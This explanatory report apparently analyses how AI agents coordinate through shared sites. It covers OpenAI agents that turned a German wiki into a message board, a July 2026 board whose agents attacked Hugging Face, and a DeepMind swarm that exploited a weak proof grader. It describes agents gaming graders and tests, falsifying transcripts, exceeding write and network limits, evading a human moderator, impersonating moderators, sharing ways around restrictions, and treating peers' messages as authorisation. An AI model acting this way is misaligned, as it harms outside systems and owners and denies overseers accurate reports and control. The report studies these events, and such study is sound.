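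If 10% of the agents instead favour one site while the rest still choose at random, about 100 agents gather there and form about 4,950 pairs. Chance meetings elsewhere bring the total to about 5,000, a hundred times as many as when every agent chose at random.

| Share of agents that favour one site | Agents at that site | Pairs that meet anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 1 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
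| 5% | 50 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 125,000 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents at a site, so the total population matters too. If only ten agents were running, a 10% preference would bring one agent to the favourite site on average, and it would probably find nobody there. With 20,000 agents, a 1% preference would bring 200.

This is hard to see from the coordination index. If 10% of 1,000 agents choose the same site, two agents drawn at random match only 1% of the time, which would look like near-total failure in a two-player experiment. The normalised index is still about 100, because random choice over so many sites would almost never produce a match. The most popular branch name in Anthropic's experiment attracted 60% of the agents, and agents on the web would need only a small fraction of that agreement to form a crowd.

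### What laboratory games leave out

Aharon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions gave every player the same five or so options. An agent on the web has to come up with its own options and may not think of the right one. Their search-and-rescue task is closer to this. A model saw a map around a missing hiker's last known position and had to name the spot where searchers had found them. Even in cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a conspicuous feature, such as a trail junction or a lake, the model missed by 2.6 kilometres on average. The best prompt about conspicuous features cut this by 170 metres. The hikers were not trying to meet the model, so the task tests search more than coordination, but it still illustrates how much a short list of options helps.

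Agents that search can also try more than one place, which players in these games cannot do. If each of the 1,000 agents leaves a note at ten random sites, any two agents have about a 1% chance of sharing at least one site. About 5,000 pairs then share a site, as many as with the 10% preference, but they are spread over thousands of sites and no crowd forms.

That calculation works only if the notes last. Suppose each agent runs for one hour at a random time within a month. Of the 5,000 pairs that choose the same site, only about 14 would be running at the same time. The rest could communicate only if the site kept the first agent's note until the second agent arrived.

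Lasting messages also change the game. Players in a single-round game choose without seeing what anyone else has done, but agents that find old notes on a site can see that others came there and no longer have to guess. Only the first few agents have to coordinate tacitly. Even if they arrived by accident, they can make an ordinary page the obvious choice for those who follow, which is how a site as obscure as DSEWiki could become a meeting place.

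Agents that can see and respond to each other may still fail to settle on one choice. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with language models in a game where players shared a goal but had limited information about one another. The models' choices were more volatile than people's, and the models were more inclined to act. A group of such models might leave a good meeting place too soon, unless the messages there give them a reason to stay.

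Finally, the experimenter in a laboratory game tells players that they have a partner and offers points for matching. An agent working on its own task must instead suspect that other agents are running and decide that looking for them is worth the time. If only one in ten of the 1,000 agents looks for others, a 10% preference brings ten agents to the favourite site instead of 100, and the number of pairs falls from 5,000 to about 50.

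Agents can also meet without looking for each other. Copies with similar tasks have ordinary reasons to visit the same sites, and the models in Aharon and colleagues' experiment made the same choice almost as often when they were simply picking as when they were trying to match. An agent that leaves a note for its own use may therefore leave it where another copy will soon visit.

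## How did thousands of agents gather on a little-used German wiki?

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking software developers. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents turned it into a message board, although nobody had told them to meet or told them where to go. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the messages, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen collected and published on collusion.wiki.

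### From lists of links to messages

The agents were looking up statistics, such as wages in US census data and education figures from the OECD. Cornelißen's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026) lists time limits from the agents' posts that fall from 65 seconds per answer to 13. Because of a flaw in the task's design, later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier groups, so an answer on the wiki could help agents that started after the agent that wrote it had stopped. The four investigators don't know whether OpenAI used the task for training or for testing.

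OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not write to it. The agents got round this by using old wikis whose software accepted their edits anyway. The first known attempts date from 11 May. The timeline on collusion.wiki places them on publictestwiki.com, while Willison mentions test edits on the practice page of UseModWiki, an early wiki program. Agents first wrote to DSEWiki on 24 May. They began with lists of links useful for their tasks, the kind of notes an agent might keep for itself. On 16 June they started to address one another, and Willison puts the following week's total at about 13,000 edits.

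Press reports give several figures for the size of the incident because they count different things, as Cornelißen explains.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | All six wikis that the investigators identified, 11 May to 2 July |
| More than 15,000 edits | DSEWiki alone, according to Reuters |
| 14,666 edits | The data set that the investigators released |
| 13,403 edits | The part of that data set that comes from DSEWiki |

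About nine in ten of the released edits must therefore date from the week after 16 June. Reports also differ on whether the episode lasted six weeks or two months. Agents wrote to DSEWiki for just under six weeks, counting the last few edits in July, but they had been trying other wikis for almost two weeks before that.

The posts carry more than 3,700 names, which is only a rough guide to the number of agents, since one agent could use several names and two agents could pick the same name. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half of the account names referred to OpenAI, as in "OAIResearchMar26".

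### What the agents asked for and offered

In many posts, agents passed on answers. On 16 June, an agent calling itself GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 wrote that the third question in its series had been about Nevada, that the answer was 20,369 and that it had been given 17 seconds. Twenty minutes later, according to Cornelißen, an agent from another group posted that it had also been asked about Nevada and had answered 20,369 "instantly".

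Agents that were behind in a series asked those ahead of them for the next question and for other details about it. One asked how long the next time limit would be and which edition of the data the question used. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Larsen as saying that agents sent out "lookahead parties". Some agents also tried to work out how the task shuffled its questions so they could predict the order.

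Other posts helped agents understand their own situation. noze describes one agent that set up a counter on an outside website and made it tick about every second and a half. When the ticks stopped, other agents would know how long the container had lasted. The agent later posted a correction because it had started the first measurement too late. Agents also exchanged tips on getting past OpenAI's restrictions. On 20 June, one agent reported success with a technique 14 minutes after another posted it.

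### The moderator and the backup pages

DSEWiki had received 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived, according to collusion.wiki, but people still looked after it. On 2 June, a moderator noticed the lists of links and removed them as spam. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, but that can only be true of the public discovery that AI agents had written the posts.

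The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks. Cornelißen writes that at the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The agents created some 4,584 pages in total, compared with the 2,640 that DSEWiki had built up since 2001. They also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone restored it.

On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was working through the pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, so the moderator would reach it last, and posted a notice telling others where to look "if this page vanishes". Some agents impersonated the site's moderators.

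Helmut Leitner, who runs the wiki from Graz, Austria, ended open editing on 4 September, the day Reuters broke the story. Anyone who wants to edit DSEWiki now has to ask him for a password.

### Why did the posts stop?

The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June. The investigators believe that OpenAI discovered the board and intervened, because internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June. Mowshowitz gives the same dates. Collusion.wiki lists both that visit and a larger one on 26 June, which involved 33 addresses and made up 30% of all the activity that the investigators attribute to people at OpenAI. The timeline published by noze includes only the 26 June visit, which could suggest that OpenAI arrived after the agents had left.

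The timing makes an intervention likely but doesn't prove it. The addresses suggest that somebody at OpenAI opened the site, but they don't show what that person did next. The edits would also have stopped if a batch of agents had finished on schedule. If OpenAI did intervene, it didn't block every agent's access, since a few more edits appeared on 1 and 2 July. Willison notes that these were about a different topic.

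### Why this wiki?

The agents had only a small part of the web to choose from, because most websites would have refused their edits. The investigators consider software that accepted them rare. Experiments on focal points suggest that it is easier to make the same choice without communicating when there are fewer options. But the agents still had to come up with the same short list, and nearly all of their messages ended up on one wiki.

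noze explains this by what the agents had in common: models trained on the same text make the same move when they face the same problem. The investigators' own search supports the idea. After the attack on Hugging Face, they went looking for other agents on the web and asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of software an agent with such restrictions could still write to. Its answer included early wikis. When they asked for examples, UseModWiki came second in its list of wikis. DSEWiki runs on ProWiki, a descendant of UseModWiki.

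This is better evidence than a test devised afterwards, because the investigators were using the model's answers to decide where to look. It would be weaker evidence if they had asked an OpenAI model, whose training might have included the incident. Mowshowitz writes that they did ask one, GPT-5.6 Sol, but their own account, which Willison quotes, names Kimi K3. That model comes from another company and probably knew of the software from ordinary text on the web. The evidence is still limited, because the investigators tried several methods and readers hear most about the one that worked. Kimi K3 also named a program rather than DSEWiki itself, and many sites may run similar software.

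An agent that remembered the program could have used a search engine to find a site that ran it. Willison thinks the agents actively searched for such wikis. Searching for the task would not have led them to DSEWiki at first, since German programming wikis don't normally cover American wages. But agents gave their pages names like "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", so an agent that later searched for wage data could have found another agent's notes if a search engine had indexed the page before the moderator deleted it.

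Luck alone can't explain why agents kept arriving in the early weeks. Agents made edits on 26 of the last 30 days before they stopped, so they must have written on at least 19 of the days before the surge of 16 June. Because each agent lasted less than an hour, new agents had to reach DSEWiki or one of the similar wikis almost every day, when there was little to read there except links. Something the agents shared, whether knowledge, search results or training, kept leading them to these sites.

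Lasting messages are a better explanation of why one wiki pulled ahead of the others. In the released data, 91% of the edits are from DSEWiki. If agents could find all six wikis equally easily and each stayed at the first one it tried, DSEWiki would get about 17% of them. If each agent looked at two wikis and stayed at the busier one, the busiest wiki would get 33%, and if each looked at three, it would get 50%. An early lead can therefore grow even if the sites don't otherwise differ.

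However, this alone would produce a share of 91% only if agents looked at nearly all six wikis. Links between the wikis could have made up the difference, or DSEWiki may have been easier to find from the start. Its share of edits may also be larger than its share of agents, because an agent on a busy board has more to reply to.

Messages also have to survive long enough for others to read them. On a popular wiki, many editors would have seen the posts and removed them. On DSEWiki, agents added pages four times as fast as the moderator could delete them. If the agents tried many sites without looking for a quiet one, their messages would still have piled up wherever people removed them most slowly.

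Willison also suggests that the model may have learned about this particular wiki in training. If agents that used DSEWiki scored better, reinforcement learning would have strengthened the steps that led them there, and later copies would not have had to discover the wiki for themselves. This could explain why the surge came three weeks after the first post, but only if the task was part of training and OpenAI updated the model between late May and mid-June. It isn't publicly known whether either happened. OpenAI may simply have started many more agents on the task that week. In July, new batches of agents made the board on the company's package store grow in the same way.

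Mowshowitz argues that the "zz" prefix seen in the later incident came from the ZZZ pages. If he is right, training may have carried the habit from one group of agents to another. But putting a Z at the front is the obvious way to make a name sort last, so the two groups could easily have thought of it independently.

The most plausible explanation is that common knowledge and searching brought agents to a handful of old wikis day after day, and the messages that accumulated on DSEWiki gave newcomers a reason to stay there. Training may have sped this up, but the public posts can be explained without it.

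This account also implies that the agents settled on DSEWiki partly by chance. If OpenAI ran the same agents again, they would probably still look for old wikis, but a different one might get the early lead. Blocking DSEWiki would therefore have done little to keep such agents apart.

### Other places where agents left messages

Volunteers soon found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was at work within hours of the report's release, according to Axios. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the new findings pointed to agent activity before and after the period he and his colleagues had first described. The agents may therefore have started before 11 May and continued on other sites after 22 June, when activity on DSEWiki stopped.

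The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is strongest for DSEWiki. Many of the agents there named the company, and noze reports that 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Neither fact is enough on its own, because anybody can sign a post with OpenAI's name or rent a computer from Azure. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents used wikis as message boards, but its statement, as Reuters reported it, doesn't list the sites.

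For the sites that volunteers found, the link to OpenAI is therefore inferred from how closely the posts resemble those on DSEWiki. Similar names and phrases are good evidence in posts from before September, when few people had seen the originals, but weaker evidence in posts written after the story broke, since a prankster could have copied them.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites, for which it can examine server records that volunteers can't see. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that on 5 October the foundation published a list of edits by agents that it "believes" OpenAI ran. The edits were not on pages that general readers would see. The foundation also said that heavy traffic from such agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but it found no sign that anyone had compromised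 its systems or data.

Some agents, again "likely operated by OpenAI", took notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation's statement, quoted in *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), adds that "this did not appear to turn into coordination". Agents had also left notes on DSEWiki, where the notes grew into a message board. This may be because visitors to a wiki can more easily find what others have written. Each Etherpad document has its own address, and the tool normally has no public list of them, so an agent could have used it without learning that another agent had been there. A wiki usually shows its recent changes to anyone who visits.

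The Mythos 5 instances in the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report, which were another company's agents, met in public code repositories instead of on wikis. Anything OpenAI's models had learned about DSEWiki can't explain that, so training on one particular site can't be a general explanation of how agents meet.

A code repository is also an ordinary place for an agent to save its work, so the Mythos 5 instances may have met there without looking for a meeting place. The attribution is firmer than for the volunteers' finds because it comes from the institute's own report rather than from names that anonymous authors gave themselves.

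### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". According to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Tuoi Tre News, the company said its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards. It also said its practices for disclosing misalignment (unintended behaviour by AI) "need to expand". It did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

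The company's technical report of 26 August on the Hugging Face attack had not mentioned the wiki. Mowshowitz also says OpenAI's reply to a letter from Congress on 31 August should have disclosed the incident, and he calls the omission a cover-up.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the wiki, and when. In early September, anonymous sources told Reuters that officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which sounds later than the staff visits in June. Both could be true if the staff who visited the wiki didn't tell senior colleagues. The same report, which Willison quotes, says some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance from others, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

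Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Disclosure alone would not have closed the company's package store, where agents had been leaving messages since May. But it might have led people inside or outside OpenAI to look for other channels before July, though the company tightened its isolation of agents only after the attack.

The public posts record what agents told one another, but not how they reached the wiki. OpenAI has the agents' chains of thought but has not published them. Outside reviewers saw chains of thought from the Hugging Face incident, but Redwood Research says the review focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training. The chains of thought from May and June could help distinguish between the explanations.

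| What mainly brought agents to DSEWiki | What OpenAI's records should show |
|---|---|
| Common knowledge of old wikis | Agents name the software before they search for anything, even in versions of the model from before May |
| Training on this wiki | Later versions of the model go straight to DSEWiki, and earlier ones don't |
| Messages from other agents | Agents try several wikis and stay where they find posts |
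| Search | DSEWiki turns up in an agent's search results just before its first visit |

OpenAI's logs should also reveal whether someone halted the agents on 22 June or their run had simply come to an end.

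## What did a shared message board change in the Hugging Face incident?

For about five days in July 2026, a message board let OpenAI agents with separate tasks work as a group. They pooled discoveries, gave one another orders and ran experiments that no agent could have run alone. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, although they often recognised that this was outside their task. The board clearly made their efforts larger and faster. It is less clear how many would have tried something similar without it, because most were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board.

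### From one request to 1,200 agents

The founder of the main board posted its first message at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. The founder had an impossible task and asked for ideas in seven words joined by underscores. Agents often seemed to understand messages like this at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or a similar model with similar tasks, though Wijk and colleagues remark that other agents might have found such a message hard to understand without more context.

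| Time | Agents taking part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 1,953 |
| End of 13 July | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

Agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the board eventually held about 1.2 million entries.

Agents had already started another board about five hours earlier in a different part of the package store, but the founder didn't know about it. The newer board overtook it within a few hours. The founder's convention of starting message names with "zz" may have helped. The tool that agents used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so messages appeared first. Mowshowitz linked the prefix to the ZZZ pages on the German wiki, but Wijk and colleagues suggest it came from a repository called "zzhacked", which the founder had seen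 when it first explored that part of the store.

OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt store to 16:01, seven hours before the time the investigators give for the founder's request. The founder had spent about seven hours testing whether it could write to the store before it contacted anyone, so OpenAI may have counted one of those test entries as the first message.

### What the investigators could see

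Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. This left out the boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. It allowed them 30 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, and they paraphrased the others.

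Within those dates, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found 93, and estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts are missing their final part, and the investigators didn't establish how most agents tried to pass their tasks in the end.

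Except for the message counts, almost everything below relies on the investigators' interpretations, which are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read and classify most of the material. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators caught the AI analysts making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were.

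### Shared findings and a shared mistake

An hour after the board opened, an agent posted a theory about how ExploitGym generated the flags that agents had to retrieve. Another agent later tested the theory on its own task and confirmed it. Within four hours, according to the investigators' short summary, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task.

A single agent could probably have discovered this cheat, since agents on the earlier board were discussing the same idea. The main board saved the others from repeating the work. When the founder's duplicate arrived the next morning, it skipped inspecting a piece of source code because it read in the founder's notes that somebody had already done so. By 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 5,000 files, most of them compressed archives.

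Agents also spread a mistake through the board. They wrongly expected the grader to check how they had obtained a flag, and they warned each other that seeing a flag too early would disqualify them. They called an agent that had done so "poisoned", although it could have submitted the flag and received full marks. An isolated agent might have made the same mistake after reading the ExploitGym paper, but through the board, agents that hadn't read the paper also learned to distrust a flag that would have been accepted.

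Agents were better at correcting errors when they could observe the outcome. Their containers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. That theory lost support when other agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. When an agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, others quickly saw that the prediction was wrong. No agent could check the theory about the grader like this, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

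### Names, mailboxes and signatures

The agents had no moderator or software to organise their messages, so they invented conventions. Many named themselves after their task numbers, adding a letter or two to distinguish agents with the same task. They started messages with words such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER or URGENT and often named the intended recipient.

Mailboxes show how such a convention could spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave messages for it, but nobody did. About five hours later, a second agent, having trouble with the growing list of messages, seems to have had the same idea independently. It told its peers how to use its mailbox and received replies. Several hours later, a third agent noticed a mailbox and copied the idea. By the end of 13 July, Wijk and colleagues counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

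Agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim a job as its "owner", post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to stop a plan. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write a certain program to a shared location. The program disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule. D looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over.

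The rules didn't always work. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody replied. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a peer was blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and had ignored its requests to pause.

These rules depended on knowing who had posted what, but anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Soon afterwards, an agent began to sign its messages cryptographically and published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the same source. Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages.

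A signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. In one case, an agent apparently accepted a signed message as genuine without verifying the signature, and acted on it.

### Who gave the orders?

The founder's duplicate became the most important organiser of the cheating research. It had a much larger budget and inherited the founder's record of what others had tried. After complaining of "too many duplicate efforts", it sent other agents hundreds of assignments, mostly aimed at making a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate to the grader.

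While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was close to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other organisers became more active. These figures are rough because the investigators counted the successor's assignments differently from the total.

The successor influenced more agents than its share of the assignments suggests, because agents often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 (30%) had received an assignment that could be traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

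The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes. About nine in ten assignments came from agents other than the successor, which couldn't enforce the ones it gave. The successor also wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. Several other agents took on that role after the attack had begun, including one that had made an important breakthrough in it.

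Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the board shut them down. By early that day, the attack's eleven most important organisers had all gone. Activity fell sharply, but the group had also lost many ordinary members, so the drop doesn't show that it depended on its leaders.

### Agents that risked their own task

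Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chance of success so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues call these self-risking experiments.

The first kind dealt with the grader. One agent suggested leaving behind a program that would keep running after the agent stopped and report to the board how the grader worked. An agent that did this would gain nothing, and a fault in the program could make the agent fail its task. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway, and some triggered false alarms and apologised to the others. The agent that suggested the idea prepared a more ambitious version but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

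The successor later revived the project and appointed recruiters to find more volunteers. After many failed attempts, a volunteer helped by a dozen or more agents reported the beginning of the command that ran the grader. The agents had also hoped to test their theory about disqualification by learning whether the grader passed or failed a volunteer, but there is no sign that they found out.

In other experiments, agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, in the hope that an easier version would replace it. An agent that failed would almost certainly have lost its task. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer did. Another agent promised to take part, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A peer urged it to keep its word because the result would save "hundreds". The agent reasoned that its "gut" was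 against giving up its remaining budget but fairness was in favour, and decided to continue. The investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

Some volunteers did disappear. On 9 July, one agent announced a test that might cause an irreversible crash, and its transcript ends right after that. Within about ten minutes, other agents had warned everyone not to repeat the test. That evening, an agent called off a different test after all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped in the previous five minutes, compared with at most four in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

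These experiments are the clearest example of something a single agent could not do. An agent that crashes can't record what happened, and an agent that has submitted its answer can't study the grader, so other agents have to be watching. Wijk and colleagues think the group also reached other milestones that even a long-lived agent would probably have missed, but they say it is hard to know how difficult those were. The group never found a general way past the check it imagined, and some of its coordination may have been a distraction.

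Many volunteers thought they were giving up very little. One with a very large budget left first objected that it would forfeit its chance, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the others, it was poisoned and wrongly believed that the grader would fail it whatever it did, which made the sacrifice seem much smaller than it was. The real grader would have accepted its flag, so it may have given up a task it could have passed.

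### From cheating to an attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On 9 July the founder found a restricted dataset there that it thought might be useful, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. Over the next few days, agents got into Hugging Face's systems using unreported software flaws and credentials that people had left exposed online.

Several agents each carried out part of the attack. One agent took up the founder's request, posted credentials on 10 July, and found the first way in early on 11 July. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. A third stopped working on the grader, alerted the others, and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. That afternoon, a fourth became the first agent known to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

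According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Agents already on the board joined the attack quickly. About 20% were taking part when the first breach was confirmed, and the share soon passed 90%. The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some took part only briefly. About 58% of all the agents that used the board over the five days joined the attack.

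### Why did they join?

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts look at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and humans did little checking of the labels.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
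| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or take a share of the work | 25 |
| To restart the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return favours | 21 |

For about 60% of these agents, the main reason was to understand or reach the grader, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The newsletter Platformer corrected its earlier account of what the agents were after because of the investigation.

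The investigators' version fits the agents' situation better. Many were sure their task had no honest solution, and most already had their flag, so a stolen answer would have been of little use. But the two aims are hard to tell apart, because an agent that looked for records of earlier attempts might have wanted either a solution or clues about the grader.

Agents often had no definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers knew that a peer had already searched one set of records and found nothing. It continued because it had a large budget, other records might contain something new, and it could help the other agents.

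Agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this but gave two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An impossible task alone might lead an agent to stop. But this agent also treated its peers' conduct as evidence that the attack was acceptable, although they had no more authority than it did.

Agents sometimes treated a message from another agent, or the absence of one, as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only its assigned target. Another agent wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent then reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. Another agent felt free to explore some cloud credentials because nobody had posted a HOLD on the board against using them.

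The same deference occasionally held agents back. One agent found a way to email the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board whether it should. A peer vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent dropped it. That peer had posted the stolen credentials, so it wasn't opposed to the attack as a whole, and the rule it enforced was narrower than any OpenAI would have set.

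Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes two that called the activity unethical or "clearly infrastructure hacking" and left, and says others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, working from earlier public evidence, knew of no agent that had tried to stop the swarm. Refusals were rare, and no agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead.

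### What did the board cause?

Agents showed some of the same behaviour before the board existed. On 8 May, four days before the first note in the package store, an agent that could not open the files it needed tried to use the store to reach the internet. On 13 May, another agent looking for a missing file searched Hugging Face with somebody else's exposed credentials. OpenAI also found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over training runs that contributed to the July agents' model. OpenAI had trained that model for persistence and collaboration, among other things.

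The agents on the board were also an unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6% of them. Anderson argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Its peers' behavior may therefore have given it an excuse for something it was inclined to do anyway.

Wijk and colleagues' data can't show how often similar agents attacked outsiders on their own. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the rest because they contained signs of the intrusion. A fair comparison would need agents with the same model, impossible tasks and large budgets, but no board. Even that comparison might understate the influence of boards in general, since the July agents' model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board.

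Transcript falsification offers a partial comparison of cheating before and after a method was shared. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts before the technique became known on the board, but none of their methods caught on. Then another agent posted its method with reusable code, and at least 30 agents had falsified something by the end of 9 July. The investigators found clear evidence of falsification in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. Individual agents were already willing and able to cheat in this way, but sharing the method made it much more common.

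(Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both can be right only if those systems use a different record. The confirmed cases were small, obvious tests.)

The timing of the attack also suggests that the board had an effect, because hundreds of agents changed what they were doing within hours of a posted breakthrough. Isolated agents would not have known about it. Some of them might have reached Hugging Face separately, but each would have had to find its own credentials and way in.

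The board's effect on the agents' willingness is less certain. One agent went ahead after a peer wrote GO, which is good evidence that a message could overcome an agent's doubts, but it is a single case. Most of the agents that joined were already working on ways to deceive the grader, and the board gave them a new target and the means to reach it. The experiments in which agents put themselves at risk are stronger evidence, because those agents gave up something they valued after others had asked or pressed them to, and a lone agent would have had nobody to make that sacrifice for.

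The agents' instructions and safeguards also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and general instructions OpenAI uses for its public products, neither of which the July agents had. OpenAI doesn't say whether the tests included messages from other agents, so it's unclear from these tests whether a model that behaves well alone would still do so after another agent tells it to go ahead.

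## What happens when designers give agents a forum?

In July, OpenAI's agents had to build their message board inside a package store, with no rules set and nobody watching. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have run experiments in which agents had places to talk from the start. In DeepMind's experiment, a method of cheating spread through a shared library in under half an hour. More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it, but the objectors had no way to stop it.

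### A mathematics conference with a weak grader

Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). They set out to study how a swarm collaborates, not whether it cheats, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They ran 100 agents, all on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and presented them to one another as peers at a scientific conference. The technology site tbreak reports that each agent had the same core instructions and a randomly assigned persona with its own mathematical speciality.

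The agents had to prove 71 statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Some were easy exercises, some were classical theorems, and others were open problems, such as whether any Fermat number (a number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1) is divisible by the square of a prime.

Agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the automatic grader, the platform copied it into the library. Agents could also send complaints to an address they believed would reach the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over.

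The instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the grader would detect any attempt, but the grader made only a few superficial checks. It didn't test whether a proof established the statement the agent was supposed to prove.

The run started at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems, about one every 92 seconds. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and discovered that the grader would accept a proof of a trivially true statement in place of the real one. It recorded this in its memory as a breakthrough worth keeping for future runs. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the exploit on the other 34 problems, about one every 48 seconds, even though the swarm had failed to solve these problems in the first hour.

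Clark recounts in *Import AI 472* that the exploit spread first through the library and later through messages between agents. Agents that browsed the library for good techniques found fake proofs, figured out how they worked and copied the method into their own notes. The platform published every accepted proof automatically, whereas an agent on the July board had to decide to share a method before others could use it. The exploit could therefore have spread even if prover-theta had not cared about its peers. The library also made the fakes look legitimate, because agents could see that each one had passed the grader.

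### Who cheated and who objected

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and took some action against it |
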